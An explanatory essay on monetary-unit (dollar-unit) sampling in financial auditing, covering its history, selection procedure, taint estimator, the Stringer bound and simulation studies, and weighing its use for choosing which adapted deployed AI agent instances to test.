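# Monetary-unit sampling as a model for choosing which adapted AI instances to test

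## The audit problem and the AI problem it might help with

Monetary-unit sampling (MUS) is a method by which financial auditors choose which entries in a company's books to check. The auditor picks entries at random, but the chances are unequal: an entry of $10,000 is ten times as likely to come up as an entry of $1,000. MUS is one case of probability-proportional-to-size (PPS) sampling, which means random selection in which each item's chance is proportional to a known number attached to it. That number is the size measure. In an audit the size measure is book value, the amount that the company recorded for the item before the auditor looked at it. (Older texts call the method dollar-unit sampling.)

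AI developers face a similar problem in choosing what to test. A developer can deploy many copies of one model for different customers, and some of those copies keep changing as they store memories, build reusable procedures or are trained further. Testing every copy thoroughly may cost more than anyone will pay. The developer could instead select copies as auditors do, with probability proportional to how much each has interacted or stored. Whether this is a good idea depends a lot on why the approach suits auditors.

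### Why an auditor samples, and why not evenly

An audit is an independent check on whether a company's financial statements are fair. Much of the work involves checking long lists, such as customers' unpaid bills or the contents of a warehouse. Checking one unpaid bill can mean writing to the customer to ask whether the debt is real, which is impractical for forty thousand bills. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in an account in order to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. Auditors justify sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining every item against the harm a wrong conclusion could do, and they seldom find that examining every item is worthwhile.

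A sample can mislead. An auditor may wrongly reject sound books, which wastes effort, but the extra checking that follows usually corrects the mistake. Wrongly accepting bad books is worse, because nothing then prompts the auditor to check again.

"Bad" here means materially misstated, not just containing a mistake. PCAOB's *AS 2105* uses the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly changing the total mix of information. To plan the work, the auditor has to turn this judgment about investors into a specified amount of money. *Using statistics in auditing* (Stoker, 1971), a talk by a principal of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, gives the example of a million-dollar balance sheet on which everyone might agree that an error of $10,000 does not matter. The auditor then sets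 a lower limit for each account, called the tolerable misstatement, because small errors in several accounts could together exceed the overall limit.

When the target is an amount of money, it seems odd to treat all entries alike. Suppose a ledger has 1,000 bills of $500 and ten bills of $50,000, so the ten large bills make up half of the $1 million total. Under uniform sampling, every bill has the same chance of selection, and a sample of 50 bills will contain about 0.5 large bills on average. About 60 percent of such samples will contain none. But a 20 percent error in one large bill is $10,000, as much as twenty entirely fictitious small bills. Stoker reported that accountants were reluctant to draw conclusions about a company from samples made up mostly of trivial amounts, and considered their reluctance justified. If the auditor samples by the dollar instead, about half of the selections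 will fall in the large bills. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any items for which accepting sampling risk is not justified, such as those whose possible misstatement could alone reach the tolerable amount.

There is also an empirical reason to favour large items. The US National Research Council report *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes a 1981 study of 55 audits of accounts receivable (money that customers owe) and 26 audits of inventory, in which entries with larger book values were more likely to contain an error. The accounting firm that supplied the data had picked audits with many errors, so the result may not hold for audits in general. The earlier reason, that the ten large bills hold more money, is a matter of arithmetic, whereas this one had to be learned from data.

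Auditors know well that this approach can miss understatement, where the company recorded less than the true amount, as opposed to overstatement, where it recorded more. The extreme case is an item that the company never recorded. As Stoker pointed out, no amount of sampling from recorded sales will turn up a sale that is not there. An auditor who worries about missing sales has to start from another list, such as the shipping records.

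### Where the method came from

Survey statisticians had the general technique first. Suppose a surveyor who wants to interview households must first choose among three districts, which contain 10, 20 and 30 households. Under selection with probability proportional to size (PPS), their chances of being chosen in a single draw are one sixth, one third and one half. The American statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz developed this method in a 1943 paper. In *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (1949), they described the earlier result as showing that selection in proportion to size is "sometimes profitable", then asked which selection chances, not necessarily proportional to size, give the least variable estimate for a fixed budget.

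In auditing, the idea of sampling money instead of entries appeared in two countries within a few years. In the Netherlands, P. de Wolff had earlier proposed checking every large entry and sampling from the small ones. Van Heerden (1961), in *Steekproeven als middel van accountantscontrole* ("Samples as a means of audit"), proposed sampling the money itself. Kriens (1962), in *De methoden van De Wolff en Van Heerden*, explained the proposal using an insurance company's list of claims paid, where a dishonest employee could enter more than the claims support. Under Van Heerden's method, the auditor numbered all the guilders on the list in order, drew guilders at random and checked the entries they fell in. If a serious error turned up, the auditor checked the whole list. With a sample of 459 guilders, the most commonly used size, a list of which 1 percent is false would go undetected about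 one time in a hundred. Kriens (1968), in *Het verdelen van steekproeven over subpopulaties bij accountantscontroles*, wrote that the method had proved very fruitful in Dutch practice.

American auditors were slow to hear of van Heerden. Their version came from Kenneth Stringer, a partner at Haskins & Sells, who began studying the available sampling plans in the fall of 1958 and found that they did not meet auditors' needs.

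Stringer's difficulty was with clean samples. Most entries in most ledgers are correct, so an auditor may check a hundred of them and find no error. One standard technique estimates the total error from the differences between recorded and correct amounts. When all those differences are zero, the estimated uncertainty is also zero, which can't be right when the auditor has checked only a hundred entries out of thousands. Another technique ignores the recorded amounts and scales up the correct amounts in the sample, so two clean samples from the same faultless ledger can give different answers. Stringer objected, in a passage that *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reprints, that "all samples which include no errors should result in identical evaluations".

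Stringer and Frederick Stephan, a statistician at Princeton, built a plan that gives a usable upper limit on the error even when the sample contains no errors. Stoker recounts two years of field trials, during which the firm's lawyers, an outside statistician and a committee of five partners each reviewed the plan. Tucker (1994), a historical study of Stringer's research, dates the plan's adoption to 1962. Stringer presented it to the American Statistical Association in *Practical aspects of statistical sampling in auditing* (1963).

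The plan assumes that errors are overstatements and that no item can be wrong by more than its book value. This is reasonable for a great many assets. A fictitious $500 bill, for example, overstates the ledger by $500. The auditor therefore knows from an item's book value, before checking it, the most it could add to the total overstatement.

### How copies of one AI model come to differ

A base model is an AI model as it is when its developer finishes training it. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use. If copies of the model only answered each question afresh, they would all be the same, and testing one would be enough.

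Many deployed systems are agents that also keep information from one task to the next. An agent works through a task over many steps and can use tools such as a browser or a file system. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the word "state" for information that stays available after the event that produced it and can affect later action. They divide an agent into four parts, any of which can change after release: model parameters, memory and context, tools and skills, and the workflow that directs the work.

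Suppose a freight company and a software team start using the same assistant on the same day. The freight company's copy works partly from the current conversation, the simplest kind of memory, which mostly does not outlast the session. It also writes notes to a file (this carrier refuses batteries, that customer wants quotes in euros) and reads them weeks later. The software team's copy gets a difficult server migration to work and saves the script with instructions for reusing it. After six months it has a library of such skills and can do in one step what used to take an afternoon of trial and error. A hospital that wants the assistant to know its own record-keeping pays for an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is trained on the hospital's examples and that the operator loads on top of the base model. The original weights are still identical in all three places.

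*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sorts these cases by where the experience is stored. It may be in the text currently in the model's context, in saved intermediate results of the model's computation, in an external store such as files or a database, or in weights that keep changing after deployment. The location matters to anyone inspecting an instance, because a person can open a memory file and delete one bad entry, but an experience that training has spread across the weights is hard to locate or remove. The paper separately sorts memories by content, into past episodes, facts, and procedures. A page of customer preferences and a page of working code may be equally long, but they probably don't add equally to what the agent can do.

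If the developer tested the base model with nothing in memory, the results may not describe the three copies. The software team's copy might now pass a task that the base model fails, because its library already contains half of the solution. Adaptation can also make a copy worse. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that irrelevant or conflicting memories can do harm when the agent retrieves them, and that repeated training can make a model forget what it knew. It also warns that an external store does not by itself give an agent any transferable capability. Many copies with large memories may behave almost exactly like the base model.

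The problem is harder for safety. Chen and colleagues note that the same content can be harmless as a passing remark in a conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory, and critical once the agent has turned it into a standing rule of its workflow. A test before release cannot cover that rule because it does not exist yet. They want evaluators to follow agents over time instead of measuring them once. This is sensible but expensive, and it leaves evaluators with the auditor's problem of too many items to check.

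### Adaptation volume and the proposal

An adapted instance is one deployed copy of an AI system with its own accumulated memory, skills or further training. A fleet is all the adapted instances of one base model in a deployment. To sample a fleet as an auditor samples a ledger, one needs a number for each instance before testing begins. The obvious candidate is adaptation volume, a count of what the instance has adapted on. There are at least three ways to count it: interactions with users, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in stored memory, or examples used in further training.

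These can differ greatly. The figures below are invented for a fleet of three instances, and each percentage is an instance's chance of selection in a single draw.

| Instance | Interactions | Stored memory tokens | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company, notes in files | 90,000 (90%) | 20,000 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| Software team, skill library | 9,000 (9%) | 160,000 (80%) | 0 (0%) |
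| Hospital, trained adapter | 1,000 (1%) | 20,000 (10%) | 5,000 (100%) |

Testers would look in a different place depending on which column they used, and none of the counts is clearly the right one. An agent can keep nothing from thousands of interactions, so the first column may include a lot of activity that had no lasting effect. Stored tokens are closer to what the agent retains, but the count falls when the agent condenses its notes, and it includes old entries that the retrieval system no longer returns. Training examples measure only one route of adaptation, so an instance with none can't be selected by that count, however much it has changed through memory. Auditors have the same problem with entries of zero book value, which they examine separately. No weighting can help testers find an instance that is missing from the operator's records entirely, just as none can help auditors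 find an unrecorded sale.

The proposal is to use one of these counts, or a mixture of them, as the size measure and to select instances for capability tests with probability proportional to it. This is appealing because operators may well have the counts already, and instances that have adapted a great deal seem a natural place to look for changed behaviour. Instances with many interactions also reach more people, which may be a reason to test them whatever their memories contain.

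Volume may not work for AI instances the way book value works in an audit. Errors in money add up across items, so two bills that are each $5,000 too high overstate the ledger by $10,000. Capability does not add up this way, since a thousand instances that each just fail a test are not equivalent to one that passes it. Volume also does not limit the size of a problem as book value does. A $500 bill cannot be overstated by $50,000, but an instance with a very short memory might hold the one script that matters. Borrowing the method therefore raises the questions of what a volume-weighted sample of a fleet can estimate, and whether volume predicts capability or unsafe behaviour well enough to guide where to look.

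## How monetary-unit sampling selects items and bounds the error

An auditor who checks perhaps sixty entries out of thousands wants to state that the total overstatement is very probably below some amount of money. This requires a rule for choosing the entries and a formula for calculating that upper limit from the errors found.

### Selecting the entries

A five-item ledger in *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* shows the steps. The items have book values of $300, $800, $600, $200 and $100. The auditor first calculates the running totals, which are 300, 1,100, 1,700, 1,900 and 2,000. Every dollar in the ledger now has a number. Dollars 1 to 300 belong to the first item, dollars 301 to 1,100 to the second, and so on.

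Suppose the auditor wants four selections. The sampling interval is the total book value divided by the number of selections, here $500. The auditor picks a random whole number from 1 to 500, say 350, and selects every 500th dollar from there, which gives dollars 350, 850, 1,350 and 1,850. The first two fall in the $800 item, the next in the $600 item and the last in the $200 item. The auditor then checks each of those items whole, because nobody can verify a single dollar of a bill.

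Any start from 201 to 400 would have picked the $200 item, so its chance of selection is 200 in 500, or 40 percent. The $100 item has a 20 percent chance. An item's chance is its book value divided by the interval, up to a maximum of 100 percent. The $600 and $800 items are larger than the interval, so every start selects them. The auditor removes these certainty items and examines them separately. Items with a book value of zero can never be selected, so the auditor has to examine them separately too. Negative balances, such as the account of a customer who has overpaid, spoil the running total. *Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method* (Lakis and Masiulevičius, 2017) advises auditors to remove them and test them separately, or to use another method.

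If errors in the ledger sit one interval apart, a sample taken at fixed steps can catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Ireland's audit regulator, in IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), tells auditors to make sure that the interval does not match a pattern in the list. Cell sampling avoids this problem. The auditor divides the running total into stretches of one interval each and picks a new random dollar in every stretch. But an item that lies across a boundary can be picked twice, and an item exactly as large as the interval is no longer certain to be picked. If half of it lies in each of two stretches, both picks will miss it one time in four. Auditors can avoid missing large items this way by taking them out beforehand.

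An auditor can also draw dollars at random from the whole ledger, without dividing it into intervals. Horgan (1998), in *A Comparison of Lahiri and Sieve Sampling with Traditional MUS Methods*, counted how many different items each procedure selects. On a real ledger of 586 customer balances, with a target of 100 and a thousand repetitions, unrestricted draws selected only 81 different balances on average, because large balances were often drawn more than once. Cell sampling averaged 96. Horgan also tried sieve sampling, in which each item gets its own random number between 1 and the interval, and the auditor selects the item if the number is no larger than its book value. This needs no running total and never picks an item twice. It averaged 100 balances, but single samples ranged from 78 to 129, which makes it hard to use with a fixed budget.

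### Taint, or the error in an average dollar

An item's taint is its error divided by its book value. If the auditor finds that a $200 bill should have been $150, the error is $50 and the taint is 0.25, so 25 cents of each recorded dollar is false. In the five-item ledger, the errors add up to $280.

| Item | Book value | Error | Taint | Chance if drawing a dollar | Chance if drawing an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
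| 1 | $300 | $30 | 0.10 | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | $800 | $40 | 0.05 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | $600 | $60 | 0.10 | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | $200 | $50 | 0.25 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | $100 | $100 | 1.00 | 5% | 20% |

If the auditor draws one dollar at random and notes the taint of the item it belongs to, the average result over many such draws is

0.15 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.14.

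Multiplying 0.14 by the total book value of $2,000 gives $280, exactly the total error. If the auditor instead draws items with equal chances, the average taint is 0.30, which gives an estimate of $600, more than twice the true error. Item 5 is entirely fictitious and holds only a twentieth of the money, but drawing by item gives it a fifth of the weight.

The result for dollars holds for any ledger. Write b for an item's book value, d for its error, and B and D for the totals of each. The chance of drawing a dollar in that item is b/B and the item's taint is d/b. In the product of the two, b cancels and leaves d/B. Adding this up over all the items gives D/B, so

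average taint of a random dollar × B = D.

Items are weighted by book value because this cancellation turns a question about a total into a question about an average. *Dollar-unit sampling and "taint"*, a short mathematical tutorial, gives the same proof but defines taint as the true amount divided by the reported amount, so the average taint can be used to calculate the ledger's total true value. The tutorial also notes that each taint lies between 0 and 1, so any statistical method that bounds the average of numbers in a known range also bounds the total.

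### The general estimator and when it is precise

Auditors can use the same idea with selection chances of any kind. Let y be the quantity of interest in an item and Y its unknown total over all items. Let p be the chance that a single draw picks the item. The auditor makes n independent draws, divides each observed y by the p of the item drawn, and averages:

estimate of Y = (1/n) × (sum over the draws of y/p).

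Dividing by p corrects for the unequal chances of selection. An item that is ten times as likely to be drawn as another gets a tenth of the weight each time it is drawn. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as every item with a nonzero y has some chance of selection. With p = b/B and y = d, each term is B times a taint, so the estimate is the total book value multiplied by the average taint in the sample.

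Being right on average does not make a single estimate close to the truth. How far estimates scatter depends on the variance, the average squared distance from the true total:

variance = (1/n) × (sum over all items of p × (y/p − Y)²).

The variance is zero if y/p is the same for every item, which happens when the quantity is exactly proportional to the size measure. If every bill in the five-item ledger were overstated by 14 percent of its recorded amount, any bill drawn would have a taint of 0.14, and the auditor could calculate the total error of $280 from that one bill.

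The actual errors in that ledger are far from proportional to book value. With the numbers from the table and n = 1, the formula gives a variance of 168,600 when the auditor draws by the dollar. The square root, a typical distance from the truth, is about $411. If the auditor draws the five items with equal chances, the variance is 14,600 and the typical distance is about $121, so uniform sampling estimates the total error much better here. Item 5 causes 88 percent of the variance when drawing by the dollar, because the auditor picks it only one time in twenty and the estimate then jumps to $2,000.

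The comparison reverses if the auditor wants the total of the true values, which are 270, 760, 540, 150 and 0. Large bills mostly have large true values, so true value is roughly proportional to book value. Drawing by the dollar again gives a typical distance of about $411, while drawing items evenly gives about $1,366. Weighting by size therefore helps to the extent that the quantity being estimated is proportional to the size measure, and can make the estimate worse when it isn't.

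These variances assume independent draws. With fixed steps from a single random start, the estimate is still right on average, but the variance formula is only approximate when selecting one small item can rule out selecting its neighbour. For example, the $200 and $100 items above can never be selected together.

Although an auditor who knew the errors in advance might prefer to draw items evenly, auditors draw dollars because a sample of dollars with no errors gives a limit in money. In the ledger from the opening example, ten large bills held half of the money and 1,000 small bills held the rest. Sixty clean bills, drawn evenly, would suggest that fewer than 5 percent of the bills are wrong. But the ten large bills are only 1 percent of the bills, so the auditor could still be wrong about half of the money. Sixty clean dollars, drawn at random, would suggest that fewer than 5 percent of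 the dollars belong to faulty bills.

### A full audit with 60 selections

Suppose customers' unpaid bills total $1,000,000, and the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, or 5 percent of that. The auditor will accept a 5 percent risk of passing the account when the overstatement is that large, which auditors call working at 95 percent confidence.

The sample has to be large enough that a clean result would be unlikely if the account were bad. If 5 percent of the dollars are fictitious, a randomly selected dollar is genuine with probability 0.95, and sixty independent selections are all genuine with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. Sixty selections are therefore enough, and the sampling interval is $1,000,000 divided by 60, or about $16,667.

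The calculation uses dollars that are completely false because this is the hardest case to detect. An item cannot be overstated by more than its book value, so a $50,000 overstatement must involve at least $50,000 of recorded money, and spreading it over more dollars makes it easier to find. If the same $50,000 came from bills for which half their recorded value was false, those bills would hold 10 percent of the dollars, and sixty draws would miss all of them only about 0.2 percent of the time.

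Auditors normally get the sample size from a table of reliability factors. Lakis and Masiulevičius set out the formula:

selections = (total book value × reliability factor) / (tolerable misstatement − expected misstatement × expansion factor).

The reliability factor depends on the accepted risk. It is about 3.0 at a 5 percent risk, so with no expected misstatement the formula gives 1,000,000 × 3.0 / 50,000 = 60, as before. Lakis and Masiulevičius report factors of 4.61 for a 1 percent risk and 0.7 for a 50 percent risk, which would mean about 92 and 14 selections. The number of bills does not appear in the formula, so ledgers of four thousand and four hundred thousand bills need the same sample size if their totals and tolerable misstatements are the same.

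An auditor usually has other evidence, so the accepted risk can be higher than 5 percent. In a simple model from the PCAOB, the auditor divides the overall risk allowed for the audit by the chance that a material error arises and survives every other check. For example, the allowed audit risk might be 5 percent, with the company's own controls missing the error half of the time and the auditor's other tests missing it 30 percent of the time. The sample may then carry a risk of 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.3), or about 33 percent, which requires 22 selections by the formula above. The PCAOB adds that the model does not include every factor that matters, and the percentages used in it are judgments.

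If the auditor checks the sixty selections and finds nothing wrong, the bound on the total overstatement is about three intervals, or $50,000, and the auditor can accept the account.

Now suppose one selected bill of $2,000 should have been $1,200, a taint of 0.4. Each selection stands for one interval's worth of money, so the best single estimate of the total error is 0.4 × $16,667, or $6,667. The auditor also needs a new upper limit, which auditors commonly compute from the taints in the sample using the Stringer bound. This bound uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count of rare events when the average count is known. If samples like this one contained 2.996 errors on average, 5 percent of them would contain none. If they contained 4.744 on average, 5 percent would contain at most one. These two averages are the 95 percent upper limits on the average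 number of errors when the auditor finds zero errors and one error, respectively.

| Errors found | Upper limit on the average count | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.996 | |
| 1 | 4.744 | 1.748 |
| 2 | 6.296 | 1.552 |
| 3 | 7.754 | 1.458 |

If the faulty bill had been entirely fictitious, the limit would be 4.744 intervals, or about $79,000. Its taint was only 0.4, so the Stringer bound counts only 0.4 of the increase:

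$16,667 × (2.996 + 1.748 × 0.4) ≈ $61,600.

With several errors, the auditor sorts the taints from largest to smallest, multiplies the first by 1.748, the second by 1.552 and so on, and adds up the products:

Stringer bound = interval × (2.996 + 1.748 × t₁ + 1.552 × t₂ + 1.458 × t₃ + …).

A second error with a taint of 0.1 would raise the bound to about $64,200. The order of the taints matters because the increases get smaller down the table. Reversing the two taints would lower the bound to $63,200, so the formula's order is the more cautious one.

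About $49,900 of the $61,600 is there because sixty selections can't rule out errors that none of them hit, not because of the error the auditor found. The formula treats the amounts affected by those unseen errors as entirely fictitious. It shrinks only the later terms by their taints, which seems somewhat improvised. Horgan describes the bound as heuristic and without a proof of its validity, although in simulations it has tended to be too high and seldom too low.

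Since $61,600 is more than the tolerable $50,000, the auditor can't accept the account on this sample, even though the best estimate of the error is only $6,667. According to IAASA, the auditor can then ask the company's management to look for similar errors and correct the books, or can do more testing. An auditor who had expected a misstatement of $10,000 would have started with a larger sample. With an expansion factor of 1.6, the usual value at this level of risk, the formula gives 89 selections. The same single taint of 0.4 would then have led to a bound of about $41,500, and the auditor could have accepted the account.

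Errors in certainty items are added to the result with no allowance for sampling. Suppose eight bills of $25,000 make up $200,000 of the million. The auditor checks all eight and draws 48 selections from the remaining $800,000, at the same interval. If one of the large bills is $5,000 too high and the 48 selections contain no errors, the bound is $5,000 plus about $49,900. The $49,900 depends only on the interval, so it does not shrink with the smaller remaining total.

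How the auditor treats missing evidence also affects the bound. If a customer does not reply to a letter about a bill, the auditor may be able to look for a later payment that settles it. If there is no suitable alternative check, IAASA requires the auditor to treat the item as misstated. Dropping the item from the sample would be dangerous because a fictitious bill is the kind that has no paperwork.

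### Four conditions, and the errors that escape

The argument above works only under four conditions.

1. **The auditor knows the size of every item before sampling.** Otherwise there is no running total, and no way to compute the selection chances.
2. **Size caps the possible error.** This keeps every taint at or below 1. If a $100 bill could be $10,000 too high, a clean sample would still limit the share of dollars in faulty bills, but it would no longer limit the total error.
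3. **The target is a sum.** Book value cancels in the average taint because the auditor wants the errors added together. The average taint does not give the number of faulty bills or the size of the worst one.
4. **The feared error is overstatement.** Items with inflated records get a higher chance of selection, and items with records that are too low get a lower one.

These conditions can also hold outside accounting. *Dollar-unit sampling and "taint"* describes the method as sampling in proportion to an upper bound and lists other uses. In a healthcare fraud case, the amount billed caps the overcharge. In a dispute over unpaid overtime, the number of days an employee worked limits what the employer can owe. For AI instances, adaptation volume seems to meet the first condition much more easily than the other three.

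The method fails in two ways when a bill is understated. Suppose the company recorded a bill at $100 when the customer owes $10,000. With an interval of $16,667, the chance of selecting the bill is 0.6 percent, although its error is larger than almost any other in the ledger. If the auditor does select it, the taint is (100 − 10,000)/100, or −99. Multiplying this by the interval gives an estimated understatement of $1.65 million for a ledger worth $1 million. The estimator is still right on average, because the many samples that miss the bill offset the rare one that includes it, but the auditor has only one sample.

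Lakis and Masiulevičius mention a proposal to add a small constant to items recorded at zero so that they have some chance of selection. They think the proposal leaves many of the method's problems unsolved.

Monetary-unit sampling cannot select items missing from the list, however the listed items are weighted, so IAASA requires auditors to obtain separate evidence that the list is complete. For debts that a company has not recorded, the PCAOB suggests sampling the payments it made afterwards. Lakis and Masiulevičius consider monetary-unit sampling a poor fit for liabilities, the amounts that a company owes, because it misses omitted items. A company that wants to look healthier has a reason to leave debts out.

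### What the auditing standards require

International and US auditing standards permit monetary-unit sampling but do not require it. ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, allows auditors to treat individual monetary units as the sampling units. IAASA's edition, updated in October 2022, calls this value-weighted selection and gives two advantages: the work goes to larger items, and samples can be smaller. Auditors may instead divide a ledger into groups by value and sample each group. In the United States, PCAOB's *AS 2315* mentions sampling with probability proportional to size only in a footnote, as one of several acceptable kinds of random selection. Both standards require that every item or unit in the population have a chance of selection, but neither prescribes the Stringer bound or any other formula for the upper limit on error.

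Auditors' use of statistical sampling has varied widely. Horgan cites a 1988 survey in which all twelve national accounting firms in the United States used monetary-unit sampling to some degree. In a 2007 survey that Lakis and Masiulevičius report, only 5.3 percent of Lithuanian auditors used statistical sampling of any kind.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes ISA 530, has no current project to revise it, according to the March 2026 version of its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). The board is revising several related standards, though, and on August 5, 2026, it published drafts of three, covering how auditors respond to risks, audit evidence and analytical procedures (IAASB, 2026). It plans to finish these three in the last quarter of 2027. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), by Australia's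 standards board (AUASB), summarises the accompanying changes to other standards. It does not list ISA 530 among them, so any change to ISA 530's text is probably minor.

The drafts could still affect how often auditors sample. Auditors currently must directly test every material account, whatever its assessed risk, but AUASB reports that IAASB proposes to drop this rule. IAASB also plans to begin reviewing its standard on materiality in 2027, which could affect sampling because auditors derive the tolerable misstatement from materiality.

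In the United States, the PCAOB has amended one paragraph of *AS 2315*, effective December 15, 2026. The paragraph concerns nonsampling risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for reasons other than sampling, such as an auditor overlooking an error in a document. The amendment does not change the rules on selecting items and projecting errors.

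## What simulated and real ledgers show about the method

For decades the Stringer bound had no mathematical proof, and the evidence for it came from trials. In a simulation, researchers build a ledger in which they know every error, draw hundreds of samples and count how often the bound falls below the true total error. An auditor can't make this count, because they have only one sample and don't know the true total. But the researchers also decide which entries are wrong, and if they scatter errors at random, the simulation can't show whether large entries are wrong more often than small ones. Records of real audits can show this, although researchers have seldom been free to choose which audits they see.

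### Ordinary intervals when errors are rare

Surveys commonly report an estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, which are calculated from how much the sampled values vary. This method is sound if estimates from repeated samples would follow a normal distribution. Neter and Loebbecke's *Behavior of major statistical estimators in sampling accounting populations* (AICPA, 1975) tested whether it is sound for ledgers. Swinamer's *Statistical Methods in Auditing* (1996) describes the procedure. Neter and Loebbecke started from four real ledgers, took the pattern of errors from actual audits, and placed errors on randomly chosen entries until 0.5, 1, 5, 10 or 30 percent of the entries were wrong. They then drew 600 samples of 100 from each version.

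The intervals should have contained the true total 95.4 percent of the time. Coverage is the share that actually did. These are the coverage figures, rounded, for samples drawn by the dollar from the three ledgers of customers' unpaid bills:

| Entries that are wrong | Freight company | Medium-sized manufacturer | Large manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% | 5% | 31% |
| 5% | not computed | 32% | 70% |
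| 10% | 90% | 45% | 87% |
| 30% | 92% | 77% | 95% |

All the errors at the two manufacturers were overstatements, and nearly all the misses there were the dangerous kind, in which the true error exceeded the upper limit. In the worst case in the table, the upper limit held in only 5 percent of samples, while the lower limit never failed.

Sampling by the dollar did not solve the problem, and at the medium-sized manufacturer it lowered coverage. Coverage there was 5 percent at the lowest error rate and 45 percent when a tenth of the entries were wrong, compared with 23 and 80 percent when Neter and Loebbecke drew entries with equal chances and scaled up the average error. At the large manufacturer, sampling by the dollar did better at the same two error rates, with 31 percent against 21 and 87 against 62. Since the errors fell on random entries, the wrong entries at the medium-sized firm may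 have held few of the dollars.

One ordinary method did produce reliable intervals, with coverage between 89 and 97 percent in all four ledgers. Neter and Loebbecke divided each ledger into twenty bands by book value, sampled within each band and scaled up the correct amounts. The bands also made the estimates far more precise. At the medium-sized manufacturer, estimates were typically off by about 36 percent of the true total without bands and about 1 percent with them. Grouping entries by size was therefore very useful, even where drawing them in proportion to size gave unreliable intervals. The banded method still has the defect that bothered Stringer, which is that samples containing no errors can give different estimates.

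Frost and Tamura (1987) looked for the cause of the failures using simulated overstatements and uniform sampling. In their results, reprinted in *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, samples of 100 with a 1 percent error rate gave an upper limit below the true total 48.5 percent of the time, compared with the planned 2.5 percent. Most of these failures came from samples with no errors, which make up about 37 percent of samples at that size and error rate. For these samples, the formula gives an estimate of zero with no uncertainty.

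Frost and Tamura tried samples of 50 to 800 entries and error rates of 1 to 16 percent. The failure rate depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors in the sample. For example, a sample of 50 at a 2 percent error rate fails about as often as a sample of 100 at 1 percent.

| Errors expected in the sample | Upper limit too low (planned: 2.5%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 33% |
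| 4 | 22% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 16 | 10% |
| 32 | 7% |
| 128 | 4.5% |

Even with eight expected errors, a large number for many audits, the risk is more than five times the planned level. At a 1 percent error rate, an auditor would need about 3,200 selections to expect 32 errors, and the risk would still be too high.

The failures continue even after clean samples have become rare, because most errors are small and a few are very large. A sample that misses the large ones gives a low estimate, and its values vary little, so the interval is narrow when it should be wide. Swinamer quotes a warning from Anderson and Teitlebaum that an auditor who treats the variation among two or three small errors as typical has assumed there are no large ones, which the audit was supposed to determine.

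### A safe bound that is often too wide

The Stringer bound includes a margin for errors that the sample missed, calculated from the number of selections instead of the variation among them. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, compared it with the normal bound by drawing 1,000 samples in proportion to size from each of a series of artificial ledgers. In ledgers of 10,000 entries with only overstatements, the Stringer bound was at or above the true total in at least 97.9 percent of samples, and often in all of them, against a planned 95 percent. The normal bound was at or above the true total in as few as 78 percent.

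This safety can be expensive. Take a $1,000,000 ledger in which 2 percent of the dollars belong to faulty bills, each overstated by a fifth, so that the true overstatement is $4,000. With 100 selections the sampling interval is $10,000, and a typical sample contains two faulty bills. The Stringer bound is then

$10,000 × (2.996 + 1.748 × 0.2 + 1.552 × 0.2) ≈ $36,600.

Nearly $30,000 of this is the allowance for unseen errors. An auditor whose tolerable misstatement was $30,000 could not accept this ledger, although its actual misstatement is less than a seventh of that amount.

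Berger and colleagues divided the average bound by the 95th percentile of the estimated totals. A ratio near 1 means the bound is fairly tight. For a ledger like the one above, with 2 percent of entries wrong and taints between 0.1 and 0.3, the Stringer bound's ratio was 3.89 at a sample size of 100. When 10 percent of entries were wrong, with taints between 0.5 and 0.7, the ratio was 1.08 at a sample size of 500. The bound is loosest when errors are few and small, as they are in many well-kept books.

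*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reported that it was still unknown whether the bound always achieves its stated confidence for overstatements. According to Berger and colleagues, Bickel (1992) later showed that the bound's confidence level is often higher than stated in large samples, and Pap and van Zuijlen (1996) showed that the bound is asymptotically conservative, meaning conservative as the sample grows without limit. These results support the bound for large samples, but an auditor with sixty selections still depends on the simulations.

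The good record also depends on the errors being overstatements. When some entries are understated, auditors can subtract the average understatement in the sample from the bound. Berger and colleagues tested this adjusted bound with 2 percent of entries overstated and 10 percent understated. With samples of 500, its coverage was 68 percent, well below the planned 95 percent.

### Tighter bounds and what they give up

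Researchers have proposed many replacements that give a lower limit from the same sample, some by using more of the information in the taints. Fienberg, Neter and Leitch (1977) did this with the multinomial bound, which rounds every taint to a whole cent, giving 101 possible values from 0 to 100. The bound comes from the mixture of these values with the largest average taint, among those that would still give at least a 5 percent chance of a sample as good as the observed one or better.

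With no errors in the sample, this gives the same answer as the Stringer bound. With errors it is considerably tighter, and in a 1985 comparison Plante, Neter and Leitch found no significant shortfall from the planned 95 percent confidence level. However, it was hard to compute. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports that the number of cases to consider rises from 429 with six errors to 4,862 with eight, and that the developers stopped at seven, even with a large IBM mainframe. Faster computers have presumably made this matter much less. The exact confidence level depends on how one defines "as good or better" and remains unknown for the definition in use.

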